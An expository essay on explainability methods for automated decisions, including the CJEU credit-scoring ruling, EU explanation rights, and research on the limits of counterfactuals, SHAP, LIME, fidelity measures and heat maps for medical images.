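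The Court also addressed the apparent mismatch between the two results. If the company had never sent CK the profile that led to the refusal, she could demand it under her right of access. If the results really differed, the company had to explain the difference.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling therefore excludes an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court left CK's dispute for the national court to decide, as the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), points out.

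The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, which is sensible if the explanation is for a lay reader. But CK, or someone helping her, could have used the list to check the company's account, while she would have to take a short, plain explanation largely on trust. The company must describe what it "actually applied", which prohibits a false explanation but does not give the recipient a way to detect one. A judge can inspect the details if the company claims secrecy, but someone who gets a believable explanation and has no score that contradicts it may never think of asking a judge.

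### What CK could learn from a counterfactual

If the company had told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she would have learned that her address affected the decision. She could then have had the address corrected if it was out of date. If it was right, she could have objected that her neighbourhood is poor evidence of whether she pays her bills, and asked for a person to look at her payment record instead.

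CK would not have learned from a single counterfactual which other changes would have worked, or whether the rest of her file was accurate. Huang and Grote (2026) illustrate this in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* with Aisha, an imaginary mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong figure for her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain level would have secured the loan, she will notice the error, because her ratio is already below that level. But many counterfactuals are true of her case, and the bank's program may well select a different one. Showing Aisha her record and asking whether it is correct would be easier and more reliable. The CJEU places that check under the general right to see one's own data, so CK would need to use both that right and the right to an explanation.

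A counterfactual is most powerful when the complaint is that the decision rested on a forbidden ground. If a model rejects a job applicant who would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, that fact alone may justify a challenge. Often the link between the counterfactual and the complaint is less direct. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose rejections for low-skilled service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and that it had little bearing on the work.

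Companies that use counterfactuals to give advice usually leave out the ones needed for such a complaint. Advising people to change their race or age is pointless, so designers restrict the search to things people can change. Testing each protected characteristic separately isn't enough. Huang and Grote describe a possible model in which an applicant would still have failed as a white person or as a man, but would have succeeded as a white man. With ten yes/no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

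### An error nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common post-hoc explanations cannot by themselves show that a decision was wrong. They leave discrimination aside and consider a person who thinks the model has misjudged them. For a loan, they define the correct decision as

$$d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

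where 1 means approval, *x* is the applicant's true data, *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with such data will repay, and τ is the probability that the lender has chosen as its minimum. The actual decision relies on a model's estimate of *p* and on whatever data the lender has on file, and either may be wrong.

In their example, they trained a decision tree on a public set of 1,000 German credit records and looked for the refused applicant closest to approval. This person had asked for a loan of 1,344 and would have been approved for 1,382. It is hard to see why a slightly larger loan should be safer, or why two nearly identical applications should get different answers. If both applications should get the same answer, one decision is wrong, but the counterfactual does not show which. The lender can reply that it should have refused the larger loan as well.

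Freiesleben and colleagues also construct a case in which this reply would be correct. Applicants have a single feature, *x*, which equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender wants to approve people above 0.5. Its faulty model instead approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The model correctly refuses someone at 0.2, but the nearest counterfactual is just above 0.25, where the model wrongly approves people.

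A counterfactual does not always reveal a mistake. A lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the adult can legally take on the debt. LIME provides even weaker evidence of a mistake. If it gives a feature an unexpected sign, this shows at most that the model's probability estimates are wrong for some inputs close to the applicant's, and these errors may not change any decision.

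The tree in the loan example was deliberately overfitted. It was right 68 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of applicants in the data were good risks, so a lender would have done better by approving everyone. The example therefore does not show how often real lending models behave so oddly, but the logical argument does not depend on how often they do.

How much this matters to CK depends on what she has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence enough to start a review from evidence enough to overturn a decision, and they expect an explanation to provide only enough for a review. Article 22(3) likewise gives people a right to human intervention without first requiring them to prove an error. A counterfactual as strange as the one about the larger loan is a good reason for a person to look at the file, but the applicant will need more than that to get the refusal reversed.

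Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that could persuade a reviewer at that point. For example, an applicant could prove that the data on file are wrong and show that the model approves her application with the correct data. She could also present relevant facts that the model never considered, as a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay.

She could also show that equally good models disagree about her. The lender's model is only one of many that the same training process could have produced, and some of the others might have approved her. For a model drawn at random from these, with decision *d̂*, and assuming that the data on file are correct,

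$$P\bigl(\hat d(x)\neq d(x)\bigr)\;\ge\;\min\bigl\{P(\hat d(x)=1),\;P(\hat d(x)=0)\bigr\}$$

If 30 per cent of the models approve the applicant and 70 per cent refuse her, then at least 30 per cent are wrong, whichever answer is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as potentially enough to reverse the decision. That seems too strong in most cases. This minimum share of wrong models can never exceed one half, and this lender could fairly reply that most of the models agree with it. Disagreement is a better argument for having someone review the case carefully than for reversing the decision.

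### Who chooses the counterfactual

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, start from the opposing interests of a company and a customer it has refused. An engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available, but a company that expects a complaint has an incentive to send one that gives the customer nothing to use against it.

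The company can choose from many explanations. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person under a common type of complex model. The company also chooses the explanation method, its settings, any comparison data and the model itself. In another test, the researchers generated counterfactuals for a typical person using a model built from many decision trees. Fewer than half of these counterfactuals also worked for a logistic regression.

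All 100 counterfactuals can be true of the model, so a ban on false explanations does not stop a company from picking the one least likely to cause it trouble. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the law's purposes when interests conflict. They add that an outside examiner can check the explanations only if she can query the model, and that if she can, she would do better to ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

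This is convincing advice for a regulator, who can run thousands of test cases. CK had one refusal and no access to the model, so her alternative to an imperfect explanation was probably no explanation. Letting her choose the variations would be a more useful response to the conflict of interests. Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access. CK could then ask what would have happened if she had been a man, had lived elsewhere or had an entry in her file corrected. The CJEU did not specify who should choose the variation in the data, so its suggestion allows this but does not require it.

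The number of queries would have to stay small, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. People may also not know what to ask. Behm, for instance, might not have realised that his disorder was relevant to the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge to help, and they accept that counterfactuals would then no longer be a cheap, standalone solution. An independent party would also have to check that the company answers queries with the same model it used for the decision, since CK's experience suggests this can't be assumed.

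### Getting the contract another way

Many people who are refused a phone contract would rather get one than win a dispute over the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but more than five years later the parties were still waiting for the CJEU to rule. If a counterfactual explanation had identified something she could easily change, she might have got a contract much sooner.

Researchers call this use of explanations recourse. In Huang and Grote's example, a job applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview, and can then look for an internship. Such practical advice may well be more useful than grounds for a complaint to someone who was justifiably refused.

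Recourse is less promising for CK. The data that the expert mentioned included her date of birth, address and sex, which a customer either cannot change or should not have to change for a €10 phone plan. Recourse also assumes that the decision was correct, so the customer has to make changes even if the company was at fault. The advice may go out of date too, because many counterfactuals for one model fail on another. An applicant could spend a year following the advice, and the company could still refuse her because it has replaced the model. A company could reduce these problems by sending the data it used along with the advice, so that the customer can first check whether correcting the data would be enough.

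### Three rights to an explanation

CK relied on the GDPR, whose right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The CJEU interpreted this condition broadly in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency. Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that a score from an outside agency counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A scoring company can therefore owe a customer an explanation even when another company sent the refusal.

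Two newer laws contain similar rights. The table compares them as they stand in December 2026.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8)(a) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
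| What the person can ask about | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the data processing | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
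| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026, through national laws | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers broader protection than the GDPR, because the protection applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes it as importing GDPR rights into lending while the EU was considering simplifying Article 22 of the GDPR. The Directive would probably not have helped CK, because paying monthly for a continuing phone service is not normally a credit agreement.

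Article 86 of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to a consumer guide by Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for the high-risk systems concerned to 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only decisions based on these systems, so it will have little practical effect before then. It also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, and Górski concludes that it will therefore not apply to credit scoring.

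The delay matters more outside lending. If a recruiter considers a model's advice but does not rely on it heavily, the GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover the rejection, and Article 86 does not yet cover it either. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants the guidelines on the AI Act to connect the right to an explanation with the right to complain, and to encourage organisations to explain decisions without being asked.

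None of the three provisions prescribes a method, and Górski doubts that a technical explanation can satisfy them on its own. He reports that lawyers shown explanations from tools such as LIME and SHAP were unsure what to make of them. He also notes that courts in Amsterdam and Austria have accepted disclosure of a model's general weights, which may not show what decided a particular case. That position is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's later ruling, which requires an explanation of how the company used the person's own data.

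Górski argues that consumers should instead receive a justification, meaning the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that leads from these to the decision. He points out that we expect this of judges and do not ask them which of their neurons fired. Unlike a list of weights, a justification would have forced Dun & Bradstreet to defend the view that CK could not be trusted with €10 a month. But a company can write a respectable justification afterwards without looking at what its model did, which could reproduce the problem the Vienna court suspected. A justification would therefore be useful to CK only if it also had to match the procedure the company actually applied.

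### Explanations and the wish to appeal

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports that explanations made people less likely to appeal, which is unexpected if explanations help people to contest decisions. Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

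On a seven-point scale, participants' average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. With an explanation, their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to participants feeling that they were treated with respect.

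People with a real case and money at stake might react differently. The averages also do not separate people who had good grounds for an appeal from those who had none. If explanations mostly discourage hopeless appeals, they save everyone time and expense. But the participants were reacting to an imagined ruling and had no model to compare the explanation with, so a false explanation might have reassured them just as well. A useful next experiment would put a mistake in some of the rulings and test whether the explanations help people find it.

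## What one explanation can establish about a complex model

Someone who receives an explanation usually wants to know about more than the case it describes. A refused loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, or whether the lender would treat a similar person the same way. The proof by Günther and colleagues, revised in November 2026, shows precisely when an explanation can answer such questions and when it cannot, even if the company is honest.

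### A test for informative explanations

The proof starts from what the reader already knows about the model, represented as a set *F* of possible models, such as all decision trees. The prediction *f*(*x*₀) for the case *x*₀ narrows this set to the models that give the same prediction. The explanation *E* narrows it further, to models that would also have received the same explanation:

$$F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

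$$F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in F_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

Almost any explanation excludes a few models, so Günther and colleagues ask for more than that. Suppose we draw some other cases at random and list every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. An explanation is informative if, for large enough samples *S*, it has a chance of shortening this list:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

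An explanation meets this low standard even if it narrows down the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around the applicant, as long as other cases can fall there. Fidelity alone is not enough, because a notice that only repeats the applicant's score describes the model accurately but adds nothing to the prediction.

### A slope and the score one unit away

Suppose a model has a single input, measured so that the applicant's value is 0. Her score is 1, and the explanation is the gradient, which here is the slope of the score at 0. That slope is 0.5, so she would naturally expect a score of about 1.5 if her input increased by one unit.

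However, the curve 1 + 0.5*x* + *cx*² has the same score and slope at 0 for every value of *c*, and its score at 1 is 1.5 + *c*. If *c* is −10, that score is −8.5. If the applicant knows only that the model is a smooth curve, she can't infer anything certain from the slope about the score one unit away.

A limit on how steep the curve can be doesn't make the slope at one point any more useful. Suppose an applicant's score is 1 and the slope is always between −1 and 1. She can work out without the explanation that the score one unit away must be between 0 and 2. Learning that the slope at her point is 0.5 doesn't narrow that range, because the curve could bend sharply right next to that point.

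She needs a limit on how quickly the slope changes. If the second derivative never exceeds *M* in size, then

$$\bigl|f(h)-f(0)-f'(0)\,h\bigr|\le \tfrac12 M h^2$$

With *M* = 0.2, the score one unit away is within 0.1 of 1.5, so it lies between 1.4 and 1.6. Two units away, it lies between 1.6 and 2.4. Five units away, it lies between 1 and 6, so the applicant can no longer be sure that her score would rise.

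### Results for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for models with many inputs. They define an anchor as a rule that the case satisfies, together with the rule's precision, the share of all cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with limited steepness | the slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
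| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is below a given limit |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth | the depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited, or no closer change would have worked |

SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its scores for inputs that exactly match the applicant's on at least one feature. A deep enough tree can score those inputs separately and assign any scores elsewhere. Additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, have the same problem if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. For these models, SHAP reports each feature's contribution correctly but does not show what a slightly different value would contribute.

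A counterfactual explanation might tell an applicant refused at an income of £30,000 that she would have been approved at £45,000. This covers only one alternative income. If the lender adds that no smaller change would have worked, she also learns that every income between the two would have failed. Neither statement guarantees approval at £46,000. Programs that search for counterfactuals also usually cannot guarantee that they have found the smallest change.

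The result for anchors shows how strict the definition is: it includes only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Suppose a lender refuses 95 per cent of applicants who have missed more than two payments. Under the theorem, this rule is uninformative, because any finite group of people the reader asks about could all belong to the other 5 per cent. But if she picked 100 such applicants at random, she could reasonably expect the lender to refuse most of them. Günther and colleagues leave a definition based on high probability to future research.

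The theorem's negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations of different cases, under the minor condition that the anchors do not overlap.

### Are real models this unconstrained?

The theorem applies to tabular data, such as credit files, and to a reader who knows only what class of model the company uses. Actual models have a fixed size, so the negative results do not strictly apply to a reader who knows that size, though knowing it may not help much. A tree with a depth of 20 can have more than a million endpoints, and the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees relies on a sample large enough to use up all of them. An explanation can therefore count as informative even if the reader learns almost nothing from it.

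Real models are also unlikely to be as erratic as the worst cases in the proof. An engineer who has seen a model behave smoothly in thousands of tests has good evidence about the next case, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and debugging. But the applicant has only her letter, so the theorem describes her position much better than the engineer's. Common models can also behave erratically. Günther and colleagues give the example of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which the decision changes again a short distance from the counterfactual.

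### Which way will the score move?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study whether an attribution shows how the model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, an applicant might want to know whether to raise or lower a value, and a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

The theorem applies to attributions with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the reference, and in a model without interactions, each feature must get the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a straight path from the reference to the case.

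Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and higher scores are better. The reference has an income of £20,000 and a score of 1, and the applicant has an income of £40,000 and a score of 3. Income must get an attribution of +2, because it accounts for the whole difference in score. The attribution is +2 whether a pay rise would help or hurt the applicant. It would help if the score rises steadily with income, but hurt if the score peaks at 5 for an income of £30,000 and falls from there on.

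Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader as someone testing a hypothesis, for example that the score is rising at the applicant's position. Specificity is how reliably she accepts the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is how reliably she rejects it when it is false, both measured on the worst model for her method. The theorem states that, however she interprets the attribution,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

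A coin toss achieves a total of 1. The result requires a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent.

The researchers also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to guess whether the output would respond when an input feature changed, and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case being explained, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

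The test of direction put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. The researchers took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, but a SHAP value also depends on whether the feature is above or below its average. In a linear model that favours high incomes, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative value for income. Read by the researchers' rule, that value would wrongly imply that earning less would raise her score. Dividing the value by the feature's distance from its average would give the right direction here. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends this correction but finds that it does not make SHAP reliable in general. The theorem still holds, because it covers every way of reading the attribution.

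Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the gradient is accurate within some distance of the applicant's input values, but she does not know that distance.

The most direct way to learn how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model again. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a response to small changes in ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs, assuming a limit on how steep the model is. For a single feature, they calculate five runs. Before telling an applicant that paying off a card would help, a lender can therefore check with little computation by running the model with the card paid off.

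### Different methods, different top features

Different explanations of the same decision may contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and whether they counted for or against the prediction. Almost all thought the features' numerical scores could not be compared between methods.

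Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. On one, which described criminal defendants using seven features, they measured what share of the top five features any two methods had in common. This share can look reassuringly high because two lists of five drawn from seven features must have at least three in common. The rankings agreed less well. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants.

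Disagreement was worse for news articles, where the features were words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. Disagreement on images depended on the size of the regions scored. LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95 per cent of their top features when they scored large regions, whereas the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001.

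The methods may disagree because they answer different questions, as with the toy lender, whose four explanations were all correct. But a user who does not know which question each method answers cannot choose sensibly between them. In 86 per cent of a separate survey's responses about resolving disagreements, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

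*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can make the same mistake. A provider can also make a model's explanations look harmless.

### Measures of fidelity that contradict each other

Another way to choose between explanations is to measure how accurately each one describes the model. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common measures and show that the three can give conflicting results.

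Infidelity tests whether an attribution predicts changes in the score. The tester alters the input *x* by various amounts *I* and compares the actual change in the score *s* with the change that the attribution φ predicts:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The other two measures test a set *T* of features that the explanation picks out as important, such as its top two. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps only those features, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when the tester removes them:

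$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x\text{ with only }T)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\text{ without }T)$$

A good explanation has low infidelity, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Low sufficiency, confusingly, means that the chosen features alone support the score almost as well as the full input does.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes/no features that gives a score of 20 to a case with all four. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one is removed. The score is 1 with only features 1 and 2, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. They compare three attributions and test their infidelity by removing one feature at a time.

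| Attribution to features 1, 2, 3, 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each measure. The top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features alone produce almost none of the score. The two lower rows badly understate the effect of feature 1, but each does better than the top row on both of the other measures.

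For an applicant who might correct one entry in her file, infidelity as calculated here is the most relevant measure, because it tests the effect of changing that entry. A clinician who asks whether the listed measurements alone would justify an alert is asking about sufficiency. A vendor's claim of high-fidelity explanations therefore means little unless the vendor names the measure and explains why it suits the user.

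### A benchmark with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by generating data from a rule they have chosen, so that they know which features matter. Katakam (2026) did this for three tasks with 20 features each, of which only five or six mattered, then trained neural networks on them. The study compared four established methods with a new one, AGOP-IxG, which multiplies each feature's distance from its average by a filtered version of the gradient.

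The table gives the average share of the most important features that each method identified.

| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.514 | **0.521** |
| LIME | **0.915** | 0.423 | 0.367 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | **0.515** | 0.478 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.463 |
| Input × gradient | 0.643 | 0.440 | 0.467 |

No method was best on every test. LIME, which uses a linear formula, was best on the linear task and worst on the other two. AGOP-IxG did best on Katakam's two other measures, but it still gave 40 per cent of its total weight to irrelevant features on the task with interactions, compared with 50 per cent for SHAP and 63 per cent for LIME.

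Katakam also used two real datasets, on incomes and credit card defaults. For each method, he removed the features it ranked highest overall, retrained the network and measured the loss in accuracy. The losses were nearly the same for all five methods. Integrated Gradients came first on the income data and AGOP-IxG came last. On the credit card data, LIME came first and AGOP-IxG came third.

Some of the weight that the explanations put on irrelevant features may reflect what the networks used. The networks for the two harder tasks matched every training label, including those that random noise had made wrong. They must have memorised some of the noise, and if they used irrelevant features to do so, a faithful explanation would have to mention those features. Katakam's correct answers come from the rule that generated the data, not from the network, so such an explanation would be scored as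 wrong on those features.

For the nonlinear tasks, the benchmark also computes the correct answers by multiplying a slope by the feature's value, much as AGOP-IxG does. SHAP defines a contribution differently, so it would score lower even if the network had learned the rule perfectly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise criticises some earlier tabular benchmarks for not generalising across explanation techniques. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that no true attribution exists to measure against. The benchmark is still useful for identifying poor choices, such as LIME for a model with strong interactions.

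### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use models people can understand directly, because explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm. The theorem by Günther and colleagues strengthens her case. If an explanation is informative only when the model is known to be simple, the company might as well show people a simple model. The toy lender's formula, 3AB + C with refusal above 2, is shorter than any of the explanations of it and answers every question an applicant could ask about the decision.

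The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models often do better, while Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that some interpretable models now perform comparably. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model, and says that most people never try to build an interpretable one. For tabular data such as credit files, it seems fair to expect a lender to try an interpretable model first and to show how much accuracy would be lost by using it. The argument for interpretable models is harder to apply to images, where individual pixels mean little to a reader.

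Readable models can also become unreadable as they grow. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) points out that additive models become harder to interpret as developers add interactions. Twenty features have 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. A model can also be simple enough for the theorem but still too complex to read. For example, a smooth function of 500 inputs may never bend sharply, so each gradient is informative, but nobody could take in the whole function.

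Even a model that people can read may not help them catch its mistakes. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting errors. An applicant also benefits directly from a readable model only if the lender lets her see it, and companies that treat their scoring formulas as trade secrets will resist doing so.

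### Publishing a guarantee with the explanation

Günther and colleagues suggest a less drastic response, keeping the complex model but telling the reader something about its limits. In the one-dimensional example, the limit on the second derivative turned a slope into a usable range of scores. For her letter to be more informative, the applicant would need to receive that limit along with the slope.

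*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes a single certificate for a prediction and its explanation. It would guarantee a minimum level of fidelity and limit how much the explanation can change when the input changes slightly. Developers can calculate this limit directly for additive models and tree ensembles. For deep networks, they can average the explanation over many slightly altered inputs to obtain a limit without analysing the whole network. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar technique to guarantee that a pixel's importance will survive any sufficiently small change to the image.

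A certificate of fidelity holds only for the chosen measure, and the four-feature example shows how much that choice can matter. A certificate of stability does not show that the explanation is about the model. For example, an explanation that always names the applicant's largest input value would usually be stable, but it would not describe how the model works. Stability is more valuable for a gradient, because a nearly constant slope around the applicant limits what the model's scores nearby can be.

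*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers stability guarantees for explanations of a network's internal workings, but warns that people could mistake an explanation certified in this way for a complete account of the model.

An outsider would struggle to check the guarantee. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) point out that an explanation based on a simple local model is trustworthy only if that model matches the deployed one throughout the region the explanation covers. That region may be so small that an auditor with only a collection of past decisions has few or none from it.

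The easiest guarantee to put in a letter may be one about direction, such as that a higher income never counts against an applicant. A lender can build this constraint into its model, much as the Wells Fargo researchers did for missed payments. If the lender tells the applicant this, the counterfactual about £45,000 also covers every higher income, provided that the rest of her application and the model stay the same.

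## Heat maps shown over medical images

A chest X-ray may have four million pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a radiologist, so software for medical images often shows an attribution as a heat map. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) reports that many large vendors of chest X-ray software mark where the suspected disease is. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the hope is that heat maps let physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant spots.

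### From pixels to a coloured patch

The simplest heat map uses the gradient. Suppose a network gives an X-ray *x* a score *S* for pneumonia. A program works out how fast that score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

A gradient heat map colours each pixel by how strongly the model's score responds to a small change in that pixel, often ignoring whether the score would rise or fall. A bright spot therefore marks a place where a small change would move the score a lot, which is different from a place that produced the score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gradient with a linear model, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂) for every input, so if a linear model scored X-rays, all patients would get the same map, whether or not they were ill.

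Gradient maps of real networks are often speckled and hard to read. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that produces smoother patches by using a layer inside the network. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds to each part of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its filters respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and its feature maps still preserve where those patterns are.

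Grad-CAM first gives each feature map *A*ᵏ a weight. The weight is the gradient of the score with respect to the map's cells, averaged over all *Z* cells:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces every negative total with zero:

$$L=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Finally, the program stretches this grid to the size of the image and colours it.

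For example, take a network with only two feature maps, each with four cells, and weights of 0.5 and −0.5:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}-0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM colours only the lower left cell and leaves the two upper cells blank, although they counted against pneumonia. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because areas with those values probably belong to other objects, and their maps located objects less accurately when the values were kept. This is reasonable for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but a radiologist may assume that the model ignored the blank upper lung, when the lack of disease there helped keep the score down.

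Averaging the gradients can also hide features that affect the score. If the gradients for a feature map were 3 in one cell and −1 in the other three, its weight would be 0 and Grad-CAM would leave it out, even though a small change in any of the four cells would change the score.

### Where the model looked and what it found there

If a scan is flagged for pneumonia and the heat map shows a red patch over the lower lung, a radiologist will naturally conclude that the model found pneumonia there. She is assuming both that this part of the image raised the pneumonia score and that it did so because of the cloudy area she can see there.

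At best, a Grad-CAM map supports the claim about location. In the example, the lower left cell is red because of the first feature map, and it would be just as red if that map responded to fluid, a tube or a texture typical of one scanner. Grad-CAM adds the feature maps, so the picture no longer shows which pattern mattered. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that if a map highlights an area in which we recognise a kidney, we still do not know whether the model recognised one.

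### Scrambling the model's weights

A heat map may even be wrong about which parts of an image the model used. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from the output back to the input. After each of the 17 steps, they made new heat maps and compared them with the originals. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change a great deal.

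The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even after the network had lost everything it had learned. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by the Grad-CAM map to get finer detail.

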